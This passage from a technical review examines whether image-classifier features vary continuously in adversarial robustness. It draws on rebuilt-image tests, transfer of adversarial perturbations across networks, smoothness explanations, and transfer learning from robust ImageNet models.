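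| 1/64 | 82.2 | 10.0 | 27.2 | 16.6 |
| 1/32 | 83.7 | 11.1 | 26.2 | 11.3 |
| 1/16 | 79.9 | 18.2 | 23.3 | 11.1 |
| 1/8 | 79.0 | 44.5 | 22.6 | 11.0 |
| 1/4 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
| 1/2 | 69.2 | 86.5 | 23.4 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 21.4 | 13.2 |

The standard network does moderately well on images rebuilt from another standard network. Its score is 19 points higher when the source network was trained at a radius of 1/256, which allows a root-mean-square change of less than a fiftieth of a brightness step per value. The score peaks at a radius of 1/32 and then declines. The adversarially trained network scores at chance for source networks trained at radii up to 1/64. Its score then rises steadily as the source network's radius approaches its own.

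The adversarially trained network's score of 86.5% at radius 1/2 may come from classifying images rebuilt from its own activations. It exactly matches the network's score on the original test images, as one would expect if the source network and the classifier were the same. The scores of about 70% on either side do not have this problem.

The standard network correctly labels most images from robust source networks, but the robust network fails to label images from standard ones correctly. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, ResNet18, and with random noise as the starting image. The measure was how often two networks gave a rebuilt image the same label. A standard and a robust network agreed on 55.5% of images rebuilt from the robust network's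 activations, but on only 14.0% of those rebuilt from the standard network's. Two robust networks agreed on about 90%. Two standard networks agreed on 52.1% or 34.7%, depending on which one supplied the activations.

On ImageNet-9 the standard network's curve has much the same shape:

| Test images | Standard network | Network trained at radius 1 | Zero-robust | Negative-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
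| Original | 94.8 | 82.9 | 49.2 | 38.3 |
| Rebuilt at radius 0 | 51.9 | 41.9 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| 1/128 | 71.5 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 18.4 |
| 1/32 | 76.7 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 20.2 |
| 1/16 | 76.3 | 44.1 | 24.3 | 23.2 |
| 1/4 | 63.4 | 49.0 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| 1/2 | 54.6 | 51.7 | 28.6 | 24.4 |
| 1 | 47.2 | 56.0 | 31.4 | 23.7 |

(The paper contradicts itself slightly on the adversarially trained network. A shorter table gives it 44.1% at radius 0 and 46.1% at 1/16.)

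In both datasets, the scores of the two ordinary networks switch order gradually. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's score rises from 18.2% to 44.5% to 70.5% as the source network's training radius goes from 1/16 to 1/8 to 1/4. If features had critical radii clustered near, for example, 0.01 and 1, source networks trained at these three radii would all have the same robust features available, and one might expect the scores to level off between the clusters.

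A gradual change in the scores is weaker evidence against a gap than it looks, because a network can also change how much it uses each kind of feature. As the radius grows, adversarial training might slowly shift weight from the fragile cluster to the robust one. The scores would then change gradually even though no feature had an intermediate critical radius.

### Noses, whiskers and whole dogs

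Springer and colleagues were less interested in the gradual change than in the zero-robust and negative-robust scores. They used them to argue for a link between robust and non-robust features, and they distinguished three types:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as a whole dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those same patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The part predicts the label well but may look meaningless in isolation.
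- Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that happen to predict the label and have no connection with any robust pattern.

If all non-robust features were of type C, rebuilding an image from robust features would not restore any of them. A classifier that uses only non-robust features would then have no useful information, so a zero-robust classifier should score at chance and a negative-robust one below it. But both score above chance on every rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, so Springer and colleagues concluded that standard networks learn type B features, which are *entangled* with robust ones. On this view, descent towards the features of a whole dog also restores the nose, and a network that responds only to the nose labels the image correctly.

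Springer and colleagues describe the rebuilt images as containing only robust features that are useful for classification. If type B features exist, that description cannot be quite right, because the nose is useful too. Ilyas and colleagues had assumed that descent does not change features outside the source network, but entanglement means that it does.

Entanglement is also fairly compatible with a spectrum of robustness, although the paper still calls features either robust or non-robust. The idea of parts and wholes doesn't require exactly two sizes. A feature might respond to the nose, the muzzle, the head or the whole animal, and an adversary would probably need a larger perturbation to overturn each one than the one before. Goh's ensembles of linear features, which are more robust than their members, behave like this. Springer and colleagues call their sketch of the types oversimplified,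 because one non-robust feature could respond to a combination of types B and C.

### Does the evidence support entanglement?

Leakage alone could explain many of the zero-robust scores. At radii of 1/16 and above, they are between 21% and 24% on CIFAR-10, about what Goh got from leaked robust features with a linear classifier. The argument therefore depends on the negative-robust classifier, whose margins are small.

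At radii from 1/32 to 1/8, the negative-robust classifier scores between 11.0% and 11.3%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so this is roughly 1,100 correct answers, compared with 1,000 expected from guessing. The standard error from the choice of images is about 30 correct answers, so chance variation in that choice is unlikely to explain the excess. But each score comes from one negative-robust classifier and one source network, and a different training run could easily shift it by a percentage point. Springer and colleagues do report getting the same result when they repeated the test with different initial weights for the standard network.

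The results also only partly match the trend described in the paper, in which the zero-robust and negative-robust scores both fall as the source network's training radius increases. On CIFAR-10, the zero-robust score mostly falls, but the negative-robust score is lowest at radii between 1/32 and 1/8 and then rises slightly. On ImageNet-9, the zero-robust score is highest at radius 1.

A more basic difficulty is that the experiment uses two different boundaries between robust and non-robust. In the training data for the negative-robust classifier, a feature counts as non-robust if a perturbation of length 0.5 can overturn it. In the test sets, a feature counts as robust if a network trained at radius ε uses it, and ε can be as small as 1/256. If robustness is graded, these two categories would overlap. For example, a feature with a critical radius of 0.2 can count as non-robust in the training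 data and robust in the test sets. If the source network for radius 1/16 uses that feature, the negative-robust classifier can also use it and will then score above chance without any entanglement.

Only the test sets for radii 1/2 and 1 avoid the overlap, and the negative-robust classifier scores 14.3% and 13.2% on those. These scores are the table's strongest evidence for entanglement because they are clearly above 10%, and reversed robust features should have pushed them below it. The remaining alternative explanation is that a network trained at radius 1/2 may retain a few features that a smaller perturbation can overturn. The rebuilt images would then contain those fragile features directly, and the negative-robust classifier could respond to them. Scoring the source network's neurons one at a time would show how many such features it has.

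The ImageNet-9 scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper puts chance at 11.1% because there are nine classes, but the classes differ greatly in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that Springer and colleagues combined. If the test images follow the same proportions, 58% of them are dogs. A classifier that ignored the picture, answered "dog" 36% of the time and spread its other answers evenly would score about 24%, which is as high as the negative-robust classifier scores on most of the rebuilt sets. Without knowing how often the negative-robust classifier answered "dog", we cannot tell whether it learned anything that carries over to these images.

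The same class imbalance probably explains why the adversarially trained network scores more than 40% on ImageNet-9 images from standard source networks, while its CIFAR-10 counterpart scores 10%. A network that only recognises the starting image is right whenever that image and the target belong to the same class. This happens 10% of the time with ten equal classes and 37% of the time with the ImageNet-9 proportions, close to the observed scores in both cases.

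The adversarially trained network fails at small radii mostly because it is robust. The rebuilt image is very close to a picture of a truck, so a network trained to ignore small changes will label it "truck". Its score would be the same whatever the small change had added to the image.

The failure does tell us something about the neurons of standard networks, though. If a standard network had neurons that responded only to robust features, descent could not match their activations without visibly changing the picture, and the adversarially trained network would notice some of those changes. Its 9.93% at radius 0 suggests that small perturbations can move nearly all of the standard network's neurons, including any that also respond to robust patterns. This agrees with the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li, in which most neurons combine a robust part with a fragile one. (It is also possible that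 descent left a few stubborn neurons unmatched, since it only reduces the total mismatch.)

Many different images produce nearly the same activations in a source network, and gradient descent finds just one of them. Nanda and colleagues searched for rebuilt images that matched the target in one network but differed from it as much as possible in another. They then measured how similar the second network's activations were for the rebuilt and target images, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two robust networks, ordinary rebuilding gave a similarity of about 0.94, but the images from this search gave less than 0.10. The scores of Springer and colleagues therefore apply to the images that gradient descent tends to find from a natural starting picture, and do not show that two networks respond in the same way to all images that have the same features in a source network.

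### The peak at 1/32

In both datasets, the standard network scores highest on images from a source network trained at a radius of 1/32. Springer and colleagues suggest that a little adversarial training removes the features peculiar to one network and leaves those that other networks share. As the radius grows further, the rebuilt images also lose type C features, which the standard network would have used as cues. Springer and colleagues conclude that robust features are more *universal* than non-robust ones, meaning that independently trained networks are more likely to learn them. In *Uncovering Universal Features*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) went on to suggest that the features of one slightly robust network may be informative about every standard network trained on the same data.

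The exact position of the peak means little, because on CIFAR-10 the scores for all radii from 1/128 to 1/8 lie within five points of each other, and the same ℓ2 radius permits only half as much change per value on the larger ImageNet-9 pictures. Part of the decline after the peak occurs because source networks trained at larger radii misclassify more of the original test images. When a source network classifies a frog as a cat, other networks will tend to classify the image rebuilt from its activations as a cat too. On CIFAR-10, the network trained at 1/2 is about eight points less accurate on original images than the standard network. But the standard network's score on rebuilt images falls by 14.5 points between 1/32 and 1/2, so the source networks' mistakes cannot explain the whole decline.

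The design favours a peak somewhere in the middle because the network doing the classifying is always a standard one. It does best with features that are stable enough for two networks to share and that a standard network still uses. A blend of two kinds of feature could meet both conditions, so the peak need not reflect a distinct kind of feature at middle radii. Klabunde and colleagues instead compared pairs of networks trained at the same radius. On rebuilt images, agreement within the pairs kept rising as the radius increased to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet, without a peak at a small radius. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, had already reported that networks of different designs become more similar by this kind of test as they become more robust, and that the features of robust networks overlap asymmetrically with those of standard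 ones.

On ordinary images, however, Klabunde and colleagues found that pairs of networks agreed less often on the label as their training radius grew. The cause seems to lie largely in the final linear classifier. When they replaced this classifier in ImageNet networks trained at radius 3 with a new one trained on the same representations, most pairs agreed more often than pairs of standard networks do. Robust networks can therefore have very similar features but weight them differently.

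## How well perturbations made on slightly robust networks carry over to other networks

A perturbation that fools one network often fools others too, even networks that the attacker has never examined. Researchers call this *transfer*, and it can be used to compare the features of different networks. Suppose an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog so that one network, the *source*, classifies it as a teapot, and a second network, the *destination*, does the same. With a thousand possible labels, this would rarely happen by chance. Both networks probably respond to the same thing in the perturbed picture and associate it with the same class. *Untargeted* attacks, which aim only for any wrong label, give weaker evidence, because two networks can misclassify the same picture for different reasons.

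*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) used the transfer of adversarial perturbations to compare 69 network designs. Retraining a design from a new random start, or with different settings, changed its score less than switching to another design did. An experimenter can instead study graded robustness by varying the source network's training radius and keeping the destination networks fixed. If the features that networks tend to share are moderately robust, perturbations should transfer best from a source trained at an intermediate radius.

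### Targeted perturbations from ten source networks

Springer and colleagues first tested this on CIFAR-10, in the same paper as their rebuilt test images. They used ResNet-50 source networks trained at various radii to perturb test images by an ℓ2 length of at most 2, then tested the perturbed images on standard networks of other designs. Targeted perturbations from a standard source mostly failed, but they did far better when the source was trained at a radius of about 1/16. Untargeted perturbations also worked best near that radius, but the improvement was slight.

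A perturbation of length 2 is 32 times the training radius of the best source network, so this network has little resistance to the attack. Its training matters because it changes which features the attack finds.

The same team extended the test to ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They made the perturbations on ten ResNet-50 networks with ℓ2 training radii of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Springer and colleagues took 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, and gave each a different wrong class as its target. The perturbations could change every pixel value by up to 16/255. On a 224×224 image, this allows an ℓ2 length of about 24, which is again much larger than the training radii.

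None of the twelve destination networks was adversarially trained. Eight were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, as ResNet-50 does. The other four were transformers, which cut the picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. One of the transformers, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions and never on ImageNet's labels.

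These are the percentages of perturbed images that some of the destinations assigned to the target class, when the attack maximised the target's total in the source's final linear classifier (the *logit loss*):

| Destination | Source radius 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
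| ViT (transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Training the source network at the tiny radius of 0.1 nearly doubled the success of its perturbations against VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold against ViT. All eight convolutional networks were easier to fool with perturbations from the source trained at 0.1 than with those from the source trained at 1, while ViT and CLIP were easier to fool with perturbations from the source trained at 1.

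The position of the peak depends on the attack as well as on the networks. Springer and colleagues repeated the test with cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise in training. The success rate against VGG16 then rose from 9.6% with the source at radius 0 to 59.4% at 0.1 and 69.3% at 1, and six of the eight convolutional networks were fooled more often with the source at 1 than at 0.1. The radius at which features are most widely shared should not change with the loss, so the peak probably doesn't mark it. The improvement over a standard source is much more stable than the position of the peak, appearing for every destination and loss function in the comparison.

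They also attacked networks that had been adversarially trained at radius 3. Perturbations made on standard networks did not transfer to these, although the perturbations were much larger than any the networks had been trained to resist. Attacks succeeded substantially more often as the source network's training radius grew. The best radius for a source therefore depends on the destination network. As with the rebuilt test images, using only standard networks as destinations favours small radii.

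### Moving the whole representation

Two networks can assign the same wrong label because they share one or two very fragile features, even if their other features have nothing in common. Springer and colleagues designed a second test to distinguish such cases from broad overlap in features. It resembles the rebuilding of test images, except that the change to the image has to stay small.

They picked 10 target images and 990 starting images, all from different classes. For each pair, they perturbed the starting image, by at most 16/255 per value, to bring its activations in the source network's representation layer as close as possible to those of the target image. Then they passed the perturbed image and the target image through a destination network and compared the activations in its representation layer. If the destination network's features respond to the same patterns as the source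 network's, the two images should produce similar activations there too.

The measure was cosine similarity, which treats each list of activations as an arrow and gives 1 if two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The scores are averages over 9,900 pairs of images:

| Destination | Source radius 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.505 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.543 | 0.449 | 0.404 |
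| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.348 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.087 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CCT (transformer) | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

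Scores in different rows are not comparable, because even unrelated pictures can have fairly similar activations in some networks and the paper gives no baseline for unaltered pairs. CLIP's score of 0.529 at radius 0 probably reflects this similarity between unrelated pictures, since perturbations from the same standard source network almost never produced the target label in CLIP.

Within each row, the score rises and then falls as the source radius increases. Seven of the eight convolutional networks peak at a radius of 0.1, and ResNet50V2 peaks at 0.5. The transformers peak at larger radii, between 0.25 and 1. A source trained at radius 5 does worse than a standard one on Xception but slightly better on all four transformers.

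The first step is the most surprising, because training the source network at a radius of just 0.01 raises the score for all twelve destination networks. That radius allows a change of less than a hundredth of a brightness step per value, so few people would call the source network robust in any practical sense.

On CIFAR-10 the changes are smaller, and the peaks lie at radii of 0.03 to 0.05. These radii allow roughly two to three and a half times as much change per input value as a radius of 0.1 does on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 scores for ViT and CLIP also peak at 0.03, alongside those of the convolutional networks, so transformers do not generally peak at larger radii, although they do on ImageNet.

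Part of the fall at large radii may come from the limit on the perturbation's size. A source trained at radius 5 has features that are hard to move, so a change of 16/255 may not bring its activations very close to the target's. The match would then be poor in the destination network too, even if it shared all of the source's features. The limit probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because perturbations from more robust sources kept getting better at fooling the networks trained at radius 3. These perturbations do move some features a long way, but those features seem to matter less to standard networks.

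### Do standard networks share so little?

Springer and colleagues concluded that the features of slightly robust networks, those with training radii of roughly 0.03 to 1, overlap substantially with the features of every standard network they tested, while the features of standard networks need not overlap much with one another. For example, one standard network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose and another to the edge of an ear, while a slightly robust network that responds to a larger part of the head would overlap with both.

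The explanation of the peak is much the same as for the rebuilt images. Adversarial training first removes features peculiar to the source network, then features that standard networks still use. If so, the peak would be evidence for at least three levels of robustness that matter: features too fragile to be shared, a distinct middle group that most networks share, and features robust enough to survive training at a large radius.

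The second half of the conclusion, that standard networks share little, has less support than the first. It rests on perturbations from a single standard network, because every source network was a ResNet-50. Those perturbations already succeeded 77.9% of the time on DenseNet121, one of the twelve destination networks.

### The smoothness explanation

Transfer could also improve because perturbations that generalise are easier to find on a slightly robust source, whatever its features are. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall in transfer by two properties that each change steadily with the training radius.

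The first is *smoothness*. An attacker follows the gradient of the source's loss, the direction in which it rises fastest. In a smooth network the gradient keeps roughly the same direction over the whole permitted distance, but in a rough one it turns sharply after a tiny step, so the attack exploits irregularities that only that network has. Zhang and colleagues measure roughness by the largest curvature of the loss around an image, σ (the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives), averaged over images.

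To see why adversarial training smooths a network, suppose that the loss L is at a local minimum at image x. The slope there is zero, so for a small radius the worst loss that an adversary can reach is approximately

L(x) + ½ · σ · ε²

Minimising this worst loss therefore also pushes the curvature down, and a larger training radius pushes harder.

The other property is *gradient similarity*, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the source and the destination at the same unaltered image. It indicates whether a small change to the image that raises one network's loss is also likely to raise the other's.

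Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness and gradient similarity for ResNet-18 sources on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 sources on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. Smoothness improved quickly at small training radii and then levelled off, because the networks were already very smooth. Gradient similarity fell gradually as the radius grew. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at small radii but not at larger ones, so transfer peaks at an intermediate radius. This explanation doesn't require a special kind of feature at intermediate radii.

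They then pooled source networks trained in many ways, not just adversarially. Smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer success on CIFAR-10, depending on the destination network and the size of the perturbation, and for 69% to 85% on ImageNette. These figures are high partly because gradient similarity is already close to being a measure of transfer. The effect of perturbation size is more informative. For attacks on VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation of transfer success with smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77 as the bound on the perturbation went from 4/255 to 16/255, while the correlation with gradient similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.82, as one would expect if smoothness helps by keeping the gradient valid over a longer distance. The ImageNet tests of Springer and colleagues used the larger bound, where smoothness matters more.

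The best training radius also varied with the dataset and the size of the perturbation. Like the effect of changing the loss function, this suggests that the features do not fix the radius at which transfer peaks.

### Two explanations that overlap

A simple calculation shows where the accounts differ. On CIFAR-10, the gradient similarity between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG16 was 0.141. If each network's gradient were the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 2.5, all at right angles to one another, the similarity would be 1/(1 + 2.5²), or about 0.14. Slight adversarial training should shrink the source network's private part if it mainly removes features peculiar to one network. Halving that part would raise the similarity to 0.23, and removing it altogether would raise it to 0.37.

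Zhang and colleagues found no such rise. They measured a similarity of 0.139 with a source trained at radius 0.01, and the similarity declined at larger radii. In this respect, slightly robust networks do not seem to resemble standard networks more than standard networks resemble one another. If so, Springer and colleagues may have underestimated how much standard networks share, because perturbations made on a rough source transfer badly even when the destination has the same features.

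The calculation is not conclusive, though, because the gradient of the loss depends on the final linear classifier as well as on the features. Two networks may compute very similar features and weight them differently, as Klabunde and colleagues found for robust networks. Springer and colleagues still found a clear peak in their representation test, which leaves out the destination network's classifier. The gradient at an unaltered image also describes the loss only very close to that image, whereas the perturbations in the transfer tests go much further.

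Smoothness is also partly related to the features a network uses. The approximation above assumes that the slope is zero. If it is not, the worst loss contains another term, the radius times the length of the gradient, which can be the larger of the two at a small radius. Adversarial training then directly penalises sensitivity to the pixels, and this sensitivity is what makes a feature fragile. A network that gives up its most fragile features will therefore tend to become smoother.

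One way to separate the two would be to find source networks that transfer well without any training on perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues tested several kinds of source. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, targeted success against VGG16 was 32.7% from standard sources, 52.4% from adversarially trained ones, and 62.8% from sources trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. That penalty is too similar to adversarial training to help much in separating the two, since it also discourages fragile features. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a better test, because it trains a network to tolerate small changes to its *weights* and doesn't directly limit sensitivity to pixels. Sources trained this way reached 65.7%.

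Perturbations can therefore transfer well without adversarial training, and success rates alone are not enough to show that the features of slightly robust networks are the cause. But sharpness-aware minimisation smoothed the networks less than the penalty on pixel gradients did, and it raised their gradient similarity with a standard VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.196. It seems to have improved transfer largely by making the networks' gradients more similar, which shared features would also do.

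The two accounts differ less over why transfer falls at large radii. Springer and colleagues attribute the fall to features that robust sources ignore and standard destinations still use. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of gradient similarity to a shift in the training data, because perturbed images differ from natural ones in how a network processes them. They found that other changes to the training data, such as blending pairs of images, also lower gradient similarity. Both explanations predict that perturbations transfer better when the source's training resembles the destination's, and the results support this. Targeted attacks on a VGG16 adversarially trained at radius 0.01 succeeded 20.2% of the time when made on a standard ResNet-18 and 43.0% of the time when made on a ResNet-18 trained in the same way as the VGG16. When the VGG16 was trained at radius 0.05, the rates were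 4.8% and 35.5%.

Those figures also bear on how quickly features change with the radius. Perturbations made on the standard network lost three quarters of their success when the destination network's radius rose from 0.01 to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, both radii are well below the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used to divide robust features from non-robust ones, so a split at 0.5 would put nearly everything that changes between these two destinations on the non-robust side.

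### Networks trained at the same radius

In the transfer tests on standard destinations, only the source becomes more robust. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* examined what happens when both networks become more robust. Its lead author illustrates the method in a blog post, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022), with one network that has a neuron for detecting cats' ears and another that has a neuron for detecting cats' tails. On ordinary photographs the two neurons fire together, because cats tend to have both, so a measure based on correlations will treat them as nearly the same feature. But if a picture of a toucan is changed until the tail network responds as it would to a cat, the toucan gains a cat's tail and the ear neuron does not fire.

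Jones reports a mean similarity of 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1, between nine network designs on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The similarity was much lower on images rebuilt from one network's features, but it rose as the networks became more robust. These results led to a *modified universality hypothesis*, which holds that different designs converge on similar features if training constrains them enough, for instance by requiring robustness.

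Nanda and colleagues found the same convergence on CIFAR-10 with two ResNets and two VGG networks. The ResNets already responded alike to images rebuilt from each other's features after standard training, and adversarial training made the ResNets and VGG networks respond alike to images rebuilt from one another's features as well.

Unlike the claim that slightly robust networks have universal features, the hypothesis predicts that robust networks resemble each other more and more as their radius grows, with no peak. Both can hold if larger radii leave fewer usable features. Robust networks would then resemble each other more because they have fewer features to learn, but they would also lose more of the features that standard networks use. A continuous range of critical radii would produce this pattern, but so would a gradual shift from fragile to robust features.

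In 2025, Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis with four measures of similarity to check whether the earlier result held for only one of them. On rebuilt images, the networks' activations became more alike as the radius grew, as their labels did, and this also held on a 100-class part of ImageNet. On ordinary photographs, how far the robust networks converged depended on the dataset. All four measures rose on the full ImageNet, but on the 100-class part and CIFAR-10, the only one that rose reliably was a measure of whether two networks give an image the same nearest neighbours.

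Ordinary photographs can make two networks look too similar, because features such as ears and tails occur together. Rebuilt images are made by following a network's gradients, so they can make standard networks look too different if those gradients are rough. The rise in similarity on ImageNet photographs is useful evidence because rough gradients cannot explain it. But Klabunde and colleagues tested no training radius between 0 and 0.25, where most of the improvement in transfer to convolutional networks occurs.

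## Transfer learning from ImageNet networks trained at different radii

*Transfer learning* tests whether a network's features are useful for tasks other than the one it learned them on, whereas the transfer of perturbations shows which features two networks share. A researcher trains a network to classify ImageNet photographs, then adapts it to a *downstream* task, such as telling aircraft models apart, which usually has far fewer labelled pictures. The researcher measures the adapted network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, without attacking it, to see how well the features that survived training at a given radius suit the new task.

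Researchers usually adapt the network in one of two ways. In *fixed-feature transfer*, they freeze all its weights and train a new linear classifier on its representation-layer activations for the downstream images. In *full-network fine-tuning*, they start from the same weights but let training change all of them. Fixed-feature transfer is the better test of the network's original features, because fine-tuning can learn features that were missing.

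Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested both methods on twelve downstream datasets. Their source networks were ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained each at ten ℓ2 radii from 0 to 5, the same ten that Springer and colleagues later used to study perturbations.

With fixed features, the best robust network was more accurate than the best standard one on Aircraft, a dataset of 100 aircraft models (44.24% against 38.52%), and on CIFAR-10 (95.50% against 81.29%), averaged over ten random trials. On a dataset of textures, the two were nearly equal, at 70.38% and 70.32%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the robust networks' lead. They scored 98.70% against 97.72% on CIFAR-10 and 86.26% against 86.19% on Aircraft, and the standard networks were slightly ahead on flowers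 and pets.

### The best radius depends on the task

These comparisons pick the best radius separately for each dataset. The full results say more about graded robustness. The table gives fixed-feature accuracy for ResNet-50, with the network's accuracy on ImageNet itself in the first row:

| Dataset | Radius 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 75.8 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
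| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 74.2 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 37.7 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 31.0 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 76.7 |

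Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with the training radius up to 3, although the network trained at that radius has lost 13 points on ImageNet and 11 on Birdsnap. Accuracy on Aircraft peaks at a radius of 1, about four points above its value at either end of the range of radii.

Salman and colleagues give the best radius as 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times less for most other datasets. The CIFAR-100 figure matches the results for full-network fine-tuning, where three of the four designs do best at 1, but with fixed features all four do best at 3.

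### One pixel, and pictures shrunk to 32×32

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best radius depends on how fine the details separating the classes are. Their example is an invented task in which every picture is black except for one pixel, whose value is 0 in one class and δ in the other. The two classes are a distance δ apart, so the pixel's critical radius is δ/2. A standard network should transfer perfectly to this task, however small δ is. A network trained at radius ε has learned to ignore changes of length ε, so it should not be able to distinguish the classes if δ is smaller than ε. If δ is 0.2, for example, a network trained at 0.1 could still distinguish them, but one trained at 0.5 could not.

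The example explains why a large radius can hurt but not why a small one helps, because in it the standard network is already perfect and the best radius would be 0 for every such task. It also treats invariance as exact, whereas adversarial training only discourages changes in the network's output near ImageNet photographs. A new linear classifier could in principle amplify a faint difference that remains in the features.

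To test the idea on real pictures, Salman and colleagues shrank every dataset to 32×32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and then enlarged the pictures again for the network. Shrinking removes fine detail, so only coarse differences between classes remain. Enlarging spreads each remaining pixel over about 49, which makes a coarse difference about seven times as long in the ℓ2 norm as it was in the small picture. These are the best radii for ResNet-50 with fixed features, and the gain in percentage points over the standard network:

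| Dataset | Best radius, original pictures | Gain | Best radius, shrunken pictures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 15.2 | 3 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 21.5 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Aircraft | 1 | 4.6 | 3 | 12.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 22.3 |
| Cars | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 11.0 |
| Birdsnap | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 9.2 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 0.05 | 0.3 | 3 | 17.1 |
| Food | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.0 |
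| Pets | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1 | 16.2 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 | 10.3 |
| Textures | 0.01 | 2.1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Flowers | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11.7 |

Shrinking the pictures removes fine detail, and almost every dataset then gives results like CIFAR's. On Pets, the standard network loses 37 points and the network trained at radius 3 loses only 13, so the standard network evidently depended much more on that detail.

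Blur alone could produce some of this effect, since the standard network was not trained on blurred pictures. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, also found that a robust network does better on such pictures. After partial fine-tuning on Caltech-101 pictures reduced to 32×32, a ResNet-50 trained at radius 3 reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for a standard one.

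The best radius also depends on more than resolution. Utrera and colleagues compared source networks with ℓ∞ training radii of 4/255 and 8/255, which on ImageNet pictures allow ℓ2 lengths of up to about 6 and 12. They tested transfer to CIFAR-10 and to KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, both of which consist of tiny pictures. With 1,600 training images, the smaller radius was better for CIFAR-10, by 83.5% to 81.1%, but the larger was better for KMNIST, by 85.5% to 83.7%. They suggest that CIFAR-10 resembles ImageNet more closely, so it benefits more from the low-level features that a large radius destroys.

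### From a varying optimum to a spectrum

The best radii for ResNet-50 are spread from 0 to 3 across tasks, and Aircraft does clearly better in the middle of this range than at either end. This is easier to explain if features have many different critical radii and each task needs features from a different part of the range. If the benefit of robust training came from one fixed class of robust features, every task that gained from them should gain most from the same source network, the one that had learned that class best. Tasks that needed fragile features would do best with the standard network, so the best radii would fall at two values, or perhaps in two ranges.

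However, a mixture of two kinds of features, robust and fragile, could also produce this pattern and the peaks in the earlier tests. Suppose that a share w of a network's features are robust, that w grows with the training radius, and that downstream accuracy rises with k√w + m√(1 − w), where k and m are the values of robust and fragile features for the task. The square roots give each kind diminishing returns. The best share is then k²/(k² + m²), which is one half if the two kinds are equally valuable and four fifths if robust features are twice as valuable. The best radius therefore depends on the task.

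The results are therefore stronger evidence against a single best set of robust features than against two kinds of features. Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures to only one size, and trying several would be a sharper test. If the best radius changed gradually as the pictures lost detail, either the features lost at each step would differ in robustness, or the balance between two kinds of features would happen to shift in a way that produced the same gradual change.

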